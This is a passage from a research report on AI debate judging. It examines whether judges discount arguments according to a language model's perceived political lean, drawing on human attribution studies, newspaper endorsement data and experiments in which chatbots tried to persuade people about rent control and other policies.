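The judge's suspicion of the text can then help either side. They may dismiss the weak argument against the cap, which leaves the case for it largely unanswered. Confidence in the left side is then 58% if the judge gives the right side a weight of 0.72, and 74% if the weight is zero, the same as if they had heard only one adviser. Or the judge may blame the weakness on the model's bias and conclude that the real case against the cap is stronger than the one on the page. If they raise their estimate of e_R from 1.0 to 1.4, confidence in the left side drops to 41%.

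Knowledge of the subject probably affects which reaction a judge has. A judge who has read about housing economics can supply the arguments the model omitted, or at least notice that they are missing, while a judge who knows little about it has only the weak argument to consider. A judge with a strong preference can choose whichever reaction supports that preference.

### When a discount is reasonable

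A judge can rationally discount a source when they have to take its word and have good reason to doubt it. If a debater says that construction fell by a tenth after a city capped its rents, and the judge can't look it up, the debater's reliability matters a great deal. A judge who treated every source as perfectly reliable would be overconfident. But the debater's politics should matter much less when the question is whether a conclusion follows from facts that both sides accept, because the judge can check that for themselves.

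One-sided selection of facts is dangerous in a consultancy because nobody points out what is missing. In a debate, the opposing copy has a reason to do so, and a claim that survives its attack deserves more weight than the same claim from a lone adviser. This protection is weaker when both debaters are the same model, because they share its gaps in knowledge, such as an important study that neither can raise. A blanket discount is a sensible response to that risk. It keeps the judge close to their prior, which is reasonable if they have learned little.

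To discount only one side, a judge needs specific grounds for thinking that the model's lean weakened that side's argument more than the other's, such as evidence that the model argues poorly against its own stance on this subject. A general reputation for leaning one way is not enough, since a model's lean can change from topic to topic. Even with good grounds, it is strange to dismiss a suspected strawman and then give the other side full weight, because an argument that has only faced a strawman hasn't been properly tested.

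A judge can also easily penalise the same fault twice. A judge who notices that the case against the cap ignores an obvious objection has already given it a lower e_R, so lowering a_R as well because the model is biased would count that fault again. The bias would justify a further discount only if it made the judge doubt something they hadn't already assessed, such as the accuracy of the figures.

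The table lists what each account predicts when the judge thinks the model leans left, starting from the 51% that full weights produce. The percentages use the illustrative numbers above.

| Account | Case for the cap (matching side) | Case against the cap (opposing side) | Confidence in the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | Loses weight | Loses weight | Moves towards the prior: 49.5% |
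| Correction for a known bias | Judge marks its strength down | Judge marks its strength up | Falls to 44% |
| Source derogation by a supporter of the cap | Keeps its weight | Loses weight | Rises to 58% |
| Source derogation by an opponent of the cap | Loses weight | Keeps its weight | Falls to 42.5% |
| Attribution theory and biased advice, if the judge overlooks the assignment | Keeps or loses weight | Gains against-lean credit | Falls to 44% or lower |
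| Attribution theory and biased advice, if the judge allows for the assignment | No change | No change | Stays at 51% |
| Weak opposing argument, if the judge thinks the model did its best | No change | Its weakness counts against it | Rises |
| Weak opposing argument, if the judge suspects a strawman and dismisses it | No change | Loses some or all of its weight | Rises to between 58% and 74% |
| Weak opposing argument, if the judge suspects a strawman and imagines a better case | No change | Judge marks its strength up | Falls to 41% |

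## Studies of people and newspapers that argue assigned or unexpected positions

A judge who fully accounted for the fact that the positions were assigned would treat both sides of the rent control debate alike, whatever the model's reputation. Studies of human speakers suggest that people only partly account for this. Other studies find that an unexpected position can be unusually persuasive, but mostly when the speaker was free to choose it.

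### Assigned arguments still look partly sincere

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave Duke University students the draft opening statement of a college debate about Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some students heard that the debater had chosen which side to argue, and others that the team's adviser had assigned it. All of them estimated the debater's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

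When the debater had chosen the side, the average estimate was 57.7 for a pro-Castro statement and 22.9 for an anti-Castro one. When the adviser had assigned it, the averages were 41.3 and 23.7, so assignment halved the gap. The students had understood the instructions, since those who read an assigned pro-Castro statement rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. The groups were small, with 60 students in this comparison, but assignment also roughly halved the gap in an earlier experiment in which 51 students read exam essays.

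This result is evidence against the idea that judges will readily suspect a strawman. People who read an assigned argument seem to overestimate how much the speaker believes it. A judge who made the same mistake with two copies of one model would think each copy partly sincere, and would have no reason to discount the case against the cap more than the case for it.

The third experiment added a cue to the speaker's likely views, his home state. In it, 121 men heard a tape-recorded speech for or against racial segregation by a student from New Jersey or Georgia, whose accent matched his home state. Students expected Northerners to oppose segregation, and the researchers assumed they would expect Southerners to support it. The speaker could draw on a list of ready-made arguments, so the content depended less on his own ideas than in the Castro experiments. Listeners estimated his true attitude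 on a scale from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against).

| Speaker | Chose to argue for | Assigned to argue for | Chose to argue against | Assigned to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerner | 37.7 | 59.7 | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| Southerner | 28.9 | 47.9 | 80.8 | 73.2 |

Among the assigned speeches, switching the side argued moved the estimate by 25 to 30 points, about twice as much as switching the speaker's home region, which moved it by 12 to 16. When a Northerner was assigned to defend segregation, the average estimate was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, as if listeners had settled halfway between the position he argued and the one they expected him to hold.

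Jones and Harris suspected that people had only weak expectations about the Southerner's views on segregation, because Southern students' own views varied a lot. Many people probably have even weaker expectations about a language model's politics. If so, judges would rely even more on the text.

Debaters who argue their assigned side half-heartedly are more likely to arouse suspicion. In the debate experiment, some students read a balanced statement with arguments for both sides. They rated its author as more pro-Castro when the adviser had asked for an anti-Castro statement (about 40 on average) than when the adviser had asked for a pro-Castro one (33). Debaters who failed to argue their assigned side seemed to prefer the other one.

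In AI debate, this could lead judges to discount only one side's arguments. If the debater arguing against the cap keeps conceding points, the judge may conclude that the model favours the cap, and a reputation for leaning left would make that conclusion easier to reach. But the discount would begin with the concessions in the text.

The judge's own views may matter too. Seven students read an assigned pro-Castro statement without first writing one themselves, and their own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the debater. The correlation was 0.50 among ten students in the same condition of the first experiment, and the third experiment showed no clear pattern. Jones and Harris suggested that people fall back on their own opinions when the speech and the circumstances conflict. These samples are far too small to rely on, but they give a reason to record judges' views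 before a debate.

Some psychologists doubt that the students were making a mistake. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, Arthur Miller argued that people assume a researcher wouldn't ask them to judge a writer's attitude from an essay unless the essay revealed something about it. A debate judge is instead asked to decide who argued better, and might not think about the debater's beliefs at all.

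Jones and Harris also pointed out that even an assigned speaker chooses which arguments to make and how to phrase them, so a fluent speech may suggest long familiarity with the cause. That clue is less useful with a language model, which can write fluently for almost any position.

The experiments measured what people thought the speaker believed. The students gave their own opinions only after reading or hearing the speech, so nobody can tell from these data whether speakers who seemed sincere were more persuasive.

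### One author, two opposite essays

The experiment closest to the case of a model arguing both sides used a single human author. Allison, Mackie, Muller and Worth (1993), as summarised in Carleton College's *How do perceivers respond to inconsistent dispositional information?*, gave 104 students an essay about Castro by a fellow student named Harris Jones and told them that Jones had been assigned his side. The students rated his true attitude from 1 (against Castro) to 7 (for Castro), then read a second essay by Jones, supposedly written nine months later for the same course. Jones had no choice of side in that essay either, and for half the students it contradicted the first.

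| Sides Jones had to argue | Rating after the first essay | Rating after the second essay |
|---|---|---|
| For, then for | 4.24 | 5.26 |
| Against, then against | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| For, then against | 3.67 | 2.13 |
| Against, then for | 2.45 | 4.17 |

Students who saw Jones change sides still treated his essays as evidence of his attitude, though the switch seems to have weakened that inference. These students moved their estimates by more than 1.5 points towards whichever side he had argued last. After the second essay, the estimates of the two groups that had seen him switch were 2.0 points apart, compared with 3.4 points for the groups that had seen him argue the same side twice.

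These averages are rough. The two groups that began with an anti-Castro essay had received the same materials before their first rating, yet their averages differed by 1.3 points, presumably by chance. The summary gives no significance tests, so the comparison between 2.0 and 3.4 is only suggestive.

The nine months between the essays also let students suppose that Jones had changed his mind, and the researchers asked them how much he had changed. Two AI debaters argue at the same time, so a judge can't explain the difference that way. If the judge assumes that one of the arguments is sincere, they may choose which one by the model's reputation, which would make a one-sided discount more likely. Or the judge may conclude that the model has no view of its own. The experiment with Jones can't show which is more likely, but it suggests that the last argument may look more sincere. Researchers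 can check this by reversing the order.

### Devil's advocates and authentic dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view because someone has asked them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who genuinely disagreed. This comparison is the closest test of whether an argument loses force when the audience knows the speaker is playing a role.

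Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with what she believed were three other people. On the first ballot, she learned that two of them also favoured a low award. In the conditions with dissent, the third, person B, argued for a high award. The participant was told either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases because the researchers had programmed them in advance.

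Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to find more support for their existing view, and did less than the authentic dissenter to make them think in new directions. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

Nemeth and colleagues (2001) tested whether people discount a devil's advocate's argument because they think it is insincere. Some participants were told that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some that the advocate disagreed with it, and others nothing about the advocate's real opinion. The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the assigned position, as measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions participants came up with. The role itself therefore seems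 to have weakened the dissent, even when participants had no reason to doubt the advocate's sincerity.

One possible reason, which Nemeth gave in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Judges of AI debates may have less need to argue with a debater, because the other debater does most of the arguing.

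Both AI debaters are playing assigned roles, so these results suggest that judges would discount both debaters' arguments, regardless of politics. The discount would be the same for a model with no perceived slant as for one with a strong reputation for leaning left. Withholding the model's name wouldn't remove it if judges still knew the roles were assigned. An experiment on perceived slant therefore has to keep the assignment the same in every condition. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general dislike of role-playing for a reaction to the model's politics.

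It is also unclear how far the result applies to debate judges' verdicts. Nemeth's participants started on the side of a majority, whereas a debate judge hears one role-player on each side and may have no prior opinion. The outcomes also concerned how people thought rather than which side they chose, and a judge who finds an argument less thought-provoking may still vote for it.

### Speakers who choose the unexpected side

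Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested their theory using the mayoral candidate's speech about the polluted river. Their readers began with neutral opinions, and all read a speech in favour of a quick clean-up. The researchers varied the candidate's background (industry or environmental groups) and his audience (the company's workers, or environmentalists and tourism businesses).

Wood reports that the results matched the theory. The candidate was less persuasive when either his background or his audience explained his position, but readers doubted his sincerity only when his audience explained it.

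Given this result, a judge may believe that a left-leaning model means what it writes in favour of the cap without giving that argument more weight. If people treat models as they treated the candidate, they may discount an argument that matches a model's perceived politics as sincere but biased. By contrast, the candidate who took the same position unexpectedly had an advantage, as against-lean credit predicts.

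In a follow-up study, Wood had 288 female students read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, Jim was strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech, or there was no information about his views. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, whichever side the reader opposed. A separate group of students rated how likely he was to take each position, and their ratings showed that his views on free speech created clear expectations. The average was 12.0 out of 15 for positions consistent with those views and 4.1 for inconsistent ones.

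When Jim took an unexpected position, readers thought he was less biased and more influenced by factual evidence, but no more or less sincere. The effect on readers' own opinions was much weaker and only marginally significant overall. One sentence in the thesis reports more opinion change for the expected speaker, but the discussion and a footnote treat the unexpected speaker as more persuasive. Neither speaker differed reliably from the one with no known reputation, so the experiment can't show whether taking an unexpected position made a speaker more persuasive or taking an expected one made him less so.

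Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected than when they knew nothing about his views. Wood's explanation was that readers took the surprise as a sign that the facts supported Jim's position, so they had less need to study his arguments. Petty and colleagues instead expected surprise to make people examine an argument more closely.

The importance of the topic may explain the difference. Wood's readers didn't consider pornography restrictions important. When Eagly and Chaiken used topics that affected students more directly, such as their future job prospects, people remembered most from speakers who took unexpected positions. A judge who pays rent in the city might therefore examine a surprising argument against the cap carefully, while a judge with no stake might take it as proof that the cap is a bad idea.

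In both experiments, nobody had told the speaker which side to take, and each reader saw him take only one side. A debating model argues against its reputation because it is told to, and the same judge also sees it argue the expected side. These results may therefore overstate how much extra credit a judge would give the model for arguing the unexpected side.

### Newspapers that endorse the other side's candidate

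Real elections provide larger samples. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. They modelled readers who want to know which candidate is better qualified but are aware that their newspaper has political preferences.

In the model, the newspaper receives imperfect information about how much better the Democrat is than the Republican. It endorses the Democrat if this information, expressed in standard deviations, exceeds a threshold p. A neutral newspaper has a threshold of zero, and a left-leaning one has a negative threshold because it needs less persuading. Readers know the threshold, and an endorsement should shift their opinion of the candidates in proportion to its credibility:

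credibility of a Democratic endorsement = φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

credibility of a Republican endorsement = φ(p) / Φ(p)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at p, and Φ is the share of the curve below p. A neutral newspaper's endorsement has a credibility of 0.80 for either candidate. A newspaper with a threshold of −1 endorses the Democrat 84% of the time, so that endorsement has a credibility of only 0.29, while its rare endorsement of a Republican has a credibility of 1.53. Rational readers should therefore discount the expected endorsement and give extra credit to the unexpected one.

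To test the prediction, Knight and Chiang used surveys that asked different voters each day which newspaper they read and whom they supported. They compared readers interviewed after an endorsement with readers interviewed before it. The sample contained 32,014 people, about 12% of whom were interviewed after the endorsement, and covered 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. They estimated each newspaper's political lean from its ownership and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement.

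Newspaper endorsements made readers more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but the effect depended on the newspaper's lean. Democratic endorsements had less influence when they came from left-leaning newspapers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and Republican endorsements had less influence when they came from right-leaning newspapers. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reported that unsurprising endorsements changed voter preference by less than 1%, while surprising ones changed it by up to 3%. Endorsements from extremely biased newspapers had little or no influence. The later journal version, *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), adds that endorsements influenced moderate voters more.

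This is good evidence that many people discount a source's expected position without ignoring the source altogether. A voter who discounted everything a left-leaning newspaper published would also have dismissed its endorsement of a Republican. The study is less direct evidence about perceptions, because the researchers estimated the newspapers' lean statistically instead of asking readers what they thought it was. Readers also weren't randomly assigned to newspapers, although comparing readers before and after the endorsement reduces that problem.

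The result may not carry over to debate, because a newspaper, like the biased adviser, chooses which side to recommend. A closer parallel would be an editor who assigned one columnist to argue for the Democrat and another to argue for the Republican, then printed both columns. Neither column would reveal which candidate the newspaper preferred or what it had learned about them. Readers would have to rely on the arguments, and the study provides no evidence about how the newspaper's reputation would affect their reading of them.

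### Politicians who correct a rumour that helps their party

Politicians can gain credibility in a similar way when they speak against their party's interests. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied a rumour that President Obama's 2010 health care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. The rumour helped Republicans, who opposed the law, so a Republican was an unlikely source for a denial.

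In May 2010, Berinsky randomly assigned 1,701 Americans to receive no information, a rumour about the health care law, or the rumour with a correction from one of several sources, according to *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief from EGAP, a network of political scientists. The text took the form of a newspaper report from Washington. Participants then said whether they believed the rumour and what they thought of the law.

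Berinsky reported in a seminar abstract on Caltech's website that a correction from a Republican politician made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to reject the rumour. In a later summary, Berinsky (2017) concluded that who corrects a rumour matters as much as how they do it, and that people across the political spectrum find politicians credible when they speak against their party's interests. This is stronger evidence that speakers gain credibility by arguing against their political lean than Petty and colleagues found for speakers who opposed their own group. But a factual denial may be a special case, because a Republican who says the panels don't exist can seem honest without seeming disloyal to conservative values.

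The seminar abstract also reports that mentioning death panels made people less certain that the panels didn't exist, even when a correction followed immediately. Debate judges read claims alongside their rebuttals, so even a good rebuttal may not fully cancel a false claim, whichever side made it.

In the rent control debate, a similar surprise for a judge would be a left-leaning model warning that the cap would reduce building. The Republican's denial was credible because he spoke even though he appeared to have a political reason to stay silent. But the model was instructed to give its warning, and the judge can read its case for the cap in the same exchange.

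## Experiments that change what people believe about a chatbot's politics

In an experiment on topics including rent control, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, without changing the chatbot itself. The warning removed about a quarter of ChatGPT's effect on people's beliefs. In another experiment, people who noticed a chatbot's bias for themselves seemed no harder to persuade than people who didn't. The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Neither experiment let anyone hear the same chatbot argue both sides.

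### Warnings before a conversation with ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited Americans online in December 2025 and January 2026. They asked each person to choose between a popular belief and the view of most academic economists on six economic subjects. The popular beliefs included that rent control increases the amount and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a US citizen. In the initial pool, 93% of people held at least one of the six beliefs with at least moderate conviction. The final sample contained 2,144 people.

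Each person then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to win the person over to the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would work best, but without inventing evidence. Participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers explained its instructions at the end.

Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, which the researchers assigned at random:

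- a waiting screen with no information about bias (the control group)
- a notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side
- a stronger version of that warning, with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it included a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. In the stronger version, Republicans also learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both portrayals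 of Altman used only factual statements and authentic photographs.

After the conversation, participants answered the original question again.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| Bias without a direction | About the same as the control group | None measurable |
| Bias against the person's party | 0.93 | 23% (95% confidence interval 9 to 35%) |
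| Bias against the person's party, stronger version | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

ChatGPT was still persuasive after the stronger warning, but the share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. One paragraph about training data had most of the effect, and the details about Altman added little. A judge may therefore not need to know much about a company to start discounting its model's arguments.

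The notice that named no political direction changed the result by only 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.09. That suggests people were reacting to the politics and not just to a reminder that AI can be wrong. But this notice was more reassuring than the other two because it described the training data as diverse and mentioned the companies' efforts to reduce bias. A blunter notice might have had some effect without naming a direction.

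No group read that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party, so the experiment can't show whether people discount every partisan source or only a hostile one. If a model has a reputation for leaning left, conservative judges are in much the same position as the people who saw the warnings, but the experiment had no group comparable to liberal judges.

The loss of persuasion didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. It also didn't vary significantly with people's trust in AI or how much they said they knew about the topic. The result for knowledge is a little surprising, because people who know a subject should rely less on the source's reputation. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison chose their sample size to compare whole groups, and differences between subgroups are much harder to detect.

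### Warned people argue back

A warning could make people less persuadable by leading them to stop paying attention, dismiss the arguments, or work harder to refute them. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for signs of each in the transcripts. They counted the words people wrote, and had a smaller OpenAI model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative or, in a separate run, more dismissive. Each conversation appeared in about 30 comparisons per run, which the researchers combined into a score.

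People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had become more dismissive or put in less effort. This fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that people use a source's reputation as a shortcut to avoid thinking.

This finding also complicates the weighting model, in which a distrustful judge gives an argument less weight. The distrustful participants apparently came up with their own counterarguments. In a debate on rent control, the other debater already supplies counterarguments, so a suspicious judge may have less to add, or may rely on the rebuttals that suit them. The transcripts can't show which happens, because no participant had an opponent's rebuttals to use.

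The 28% figure is also hard to apply to debate because ChatGPT answered what people wrote, so someone who raised more objections received different replies. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT spending its three turns on those objections instead of developing its own case. A debate judge who reads a finished transcript can't change it by arguing back.

Warned people also thought less of the conversation. After the stronger warning, they rated ChatGPT's arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, while their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10. They seem to have applied the warning mostly to the arguments in that conversation.

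### Did it matter which side ChatGPT argued?

The six topics allow a rough test of whether people give ChatGPT more credit when it argues against its supposed lean. ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view, which either matched or went against the lean described in the warning, depending on the topic and the person's party.

| Person and belief | Lean in the warning | ChatGPT's argument | If people apply a blanket discount | If people give against-lean credit |
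|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat who thinks rent control improves housing | Right | Rent control makes housing worse (matches the lean) | Warning reduces persuasion | Warning reduces persuasion |
| Republican who thinks rent control improves housing | Left | Rent control makes housing worse (against the lean) | Warning reduces persuasion | Warning increases persuasion |
| Republican who thinks tax cuts pay for themselves | Left | Tax cuts lose revenue (matches the lean) | Warning reduces persuasion | Warning reduces persuasion |
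| Democrat who thinks tax cuts pay for themselves | Right | Tax cuts lose revenue (against the lean) | Warning reduces persuasion | Warning increases persuasion |

In an appendix, DiGiuseppe and Robison divided participants by whether their belief fitted their party. They report that the warnings still reduced persuasion after accounting for party fit. One group consisted of Republicans with the popular beliefs about rent control, trade deficits or buying American goods, and Democrats with the popular beliefs about tax cuts, government budgets or immigration. The main text treats these people as out of step with their party, while the appendix caption labels the same combinations "alignment", but this difference in wording doesn't affect the comparison.

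This counts against a strong form of against-lean credit, because if people gave much credit for unexpected arguments, the effect should have appeared here. A Republican who has just read that ChatGPT leans left has good reason to be impressed when it argues against rent control. ChatGPT also appeared to have chosen its position freely, which should have made the surprise more informative than it would be in a debate with assigned positions.

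The stronger warning reduced belief change by 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.086. If equal numbers of people heard arguments that matched the stated lean and arguments that didn't, the difference in the warning's effect between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.17. If the warning worked only on people who heard a matching argument, it would have to reduce belief change by about 0.68 points in that group, and the researchers would very probably have noticed so large a gap. They could easily have missed a smaller one, such as a reduction of 0.45 points in that group and 0.23 in the other.

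This calculation assumes that the researchers classified the beliefs correctly, which is doubtful for two of the six. They counted Republicans who think trade deficits are bad as out of step with their party, but Trump has complained about trade deficits for years. "Buy American" policies appeal to voters of both parties. If a third of the people in each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 0.68 would show up as only about 0.23, and the experiment might well have missed a gap of that size too.

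Participants may also not have recognised which side an argument supported. Someone who hears that rent control reduces the supply of housing may think of this as an economic claim rather than a conservative one. To give a source credit for arguing against its lean, people must know which position its politics would favour, and the warnings described the lean only in general terms.

Even if the appendix result is right, it doesn't establish a blanket discount, because every participant heard an argument against something they believed. People who lower their opinion of a source whenever its message is unwelcome would behave the same way in all four rows of the table. The two explanations predict different verdicts in a debate. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that judges would be impressed by a left-leaning model's case against rent control, but it doesn't show which discount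 they would apply.

### Chatbots that surprise people about their party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues tested unexpected positions more directly in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their position on it. Each person then discussed the issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the person. A Republican who opposed a rent cap, for example, could meet a Republican chatbot that unexpectedly supported one.

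The study was mainly about hostility between parties. People rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Before the experiment, they rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other. The table compares three groups with people who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
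| Own party, disagreed (unexpected) | −3.1 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agreed (unexpected) | −5.3 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagreed (expected) | −3.0 | −0.26 |

The third group's warmth result disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had misread the chatbot's position, but the results for the unexpected pairings held. Surprising people about what a party's supporters think therefore seems to have made them a little less hostile, though almost all of the differences were gone a month later.

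For against-lean credit, the useful comparison is between the two chatbots that disagreed with the person. The one from the person's own party was taking an unexpected position, and the one from the other party an expected one. Neither detectably changed people's own positions on the issue, and positions didn't detectably change in any other group either.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the credit for a surprising party label. None of the chatbots persuaded anyone, so the label had no persuasion to strengthen. People had chosen issues that mattered to them, and the chatbot's job was to speak as a civil member of its party, whereas ChatGPT in the warning experiment was told to be as persuasive as possible. The outcome also measured whether people's positions became more or less extreme, which only indirectly shows whether they moved towards the chatbot's side.

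The fall in trust is more relevant to a debate. Attribution theory predicts that people will find an unexpected argument more credible, but trust in AI fell most after the unexpected pairings. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. The question was also about AI in general, so people may have trusted the particular argument more than this suggests. Still, participants thought these chatbots represented their supposed parties less accurately. They may have seen a Republican chatbot that supports rent control as a poor imitation of a Republican rather than an honest one.

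A judge could have the same reaction to a left-leaning model that argues against the cap. This would resemble suspecting a strawman, but the suspicion would come from the mismatch between speaker and position rather than from a weak argument. Kim and colleagues gave their chatbots an explicit party, though, while a judge has to infer a model's politics.

After exchanging up to four messages with the chatbot about an issue they chose, more than a quarter of the participants didn't perceive its position as the researchers intended. Researchers can't assume that judges understand a model's supposed politics just because the instructions state them.

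### Bias that people have to notice for themselves

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans each used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers did not warn them that the model might be biased. In one task, participants asked the model about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played the mayor of a city and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, with advice from the model. The tasks came in random order.

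The biased models changed people's budget choices even when the bias clashed with their party. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut the education budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness. In a debate, the opposing debater could raise considerations the first one left out.

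Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the model had been biased, and 54% of those who had used a biased version said that it probably or definitely had. Noticing the bias made no significant difference in either task, so these people had apparently moved about as much as those who hadn't noticed. If so, a judge could see that a model leans left and still give its arguments just as much weight, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% loss after a warning.

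Aldahoul and colleagues measured 43 models' political positions and also ran an experiment in which 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, people either had a three-minute conversation with a model or gave their opinion without one. Some models had instructions to argue for a particular side, while others had a measured lean on the topic but no such instructions. Here too, participants didn't know which model they were using or which side it was supposed to take.

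Models instructed to argue a side had a persuasive effect 10.6 percentage points larger than models without such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked ones with a clear lean on the topic. In these short conversations, the position a model argued mattered much more than the position it would have taken if asked. Two AI debaters with assigned positions are closer to the instructed models.

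People changed their views less when the model argued against their own party, even without a warning or a brand name. The side a model argues can therefore reduce its influence even when nobody has described its politics. In a debate on rent control, Republican judges might resist the argument in favor whichever model wrote it, and they would not be discounting it because of the model's perceived slant.

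Models instructed to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds of agreeing with it by 2.16, while those instructed to argue the liberal side multiplied the odds of agreeing with theirs by about 1.5. The difference could mean that people give a chatbot extra credit for arguing against its perceived politics, since a conservative argument would surprise them if they assume that AI leans left. But Aldahoul and colleagues used different models for the two sides, so the conservative ones may have argued better.

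### Why a warning might work when noticing doesn't

Sample size partly explains why Fisher and colleagues' result conflicts with DiGiuseppe and Robison's. Among Democrats asked about conservative topics, Fisher and colleagues estimated the conservative model's effect at 0.98, with a standard error of about 0.36. A 28% reduction in that effect would be 0.27, which is smaller than the standard error. Their experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a discount of that size among the people who noticed, even if all of them applied it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that low statistical power may explain their result.

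They also didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias. Some conversations were probably more one-sided than others, and a very one-sided conversation may be both easier to recognise as biased and more persuasive. In that case, people who noticed the bias could have discounted what they read and still moved as far as everyone else. Asking people about bias only after both tasks adds to the problem, because being persuaded, or resisting persuasion, could affect whether they call the model biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this by randomly choosing who saw a warning.

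The two studies also concern different beliefs. The warnings that worked were about ChatGPT being biased against the person's own party. Fisher and colleagues counted anyone who thought the model was biased, including Democrats who had used the liberal model and Republicans who had used the conservative one. Some of the 54% may also have thought that all AI is biased. The closest equivalent in the warning experiment, the notice that mentioned bias without a direction, had no measurable effect either. People may resist only if they believe the model is biased toward the other side.

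Timing could also matter, because a person warned in advance can object from the first message, while someone who notices a bias halfway through has already absorbed several arguments. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) show that an early description can keep influencing people's judgement, though they described a model's abilities, not its politics. They had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models, after reading a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one.

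Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among people who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close, so their ratings still partly reflected what they had read beforehand. The quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored, depended on the model they actually used and not on the description.

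The descriptions changed people's opinions but not the quality of their work. Morabito and colleagues point out that this may not hold when people are taking advice. A model can write a good message for someone who thinks little of it, but advice has an effect only if the person accepts it, so distrust directly changes the result. Judging a debate is more like taking advice, because the judge produces only an opinion of the arguments, and there is no separate piece of work that could turn out well despite the judge's distrust.

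Participants might also treat the researchers' warning as a hint about how to behave. If researchers say that ChatGPT is biased against conservatives, a conservative may worry about looking naive if ChatGPT persuades them. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the warning that didn't say which side ChatGPT was biased against also hinted that participants should be careful, and it changed nothing. But a judge who has only a vague impression of a model from the news may react less strongly than someone who has just read a paragraph about training data biased against their side.

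Low statistical power and the difference between hostile and general bias seem enough to explain the conflict. The randomised warnings suggest that a belief about a chatbot's politics can reduce its influence, and they are the better evidence on that question. Fisher and colleagues' result is mainly a reason not to assume that judges who notice a slant will correct for it on their own.

### No chatbot argued against itself

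None of the four experiments with political chatbots had one chatbot argue against itself, as it would in a debate. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues came closest. The same person could hear a conservative argument about gun control and a liberal one about taxes, though possibly from different models. Some people also discussed a proposal with a neutral model instructed to present both sides, but that is different from making two opposing cases that are each meant to win. People also didn't know which model they were talking to.

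The 28% loss therefore applies to consultancy. Its effect on a debate verdict would depend on whether people discounted all arguments or resisted only those they didn't want to hear.

In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, some Democrats who supported rent control read that ChatGPT leaned right and then heard it argue against rent control. None of them also heard it argue for rent control. They might have welcomed that argument as an admission from the other side, or distrusted it as much as the argument against, and the experiment can't show which.

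## Debate experiments in which one model argued both sides

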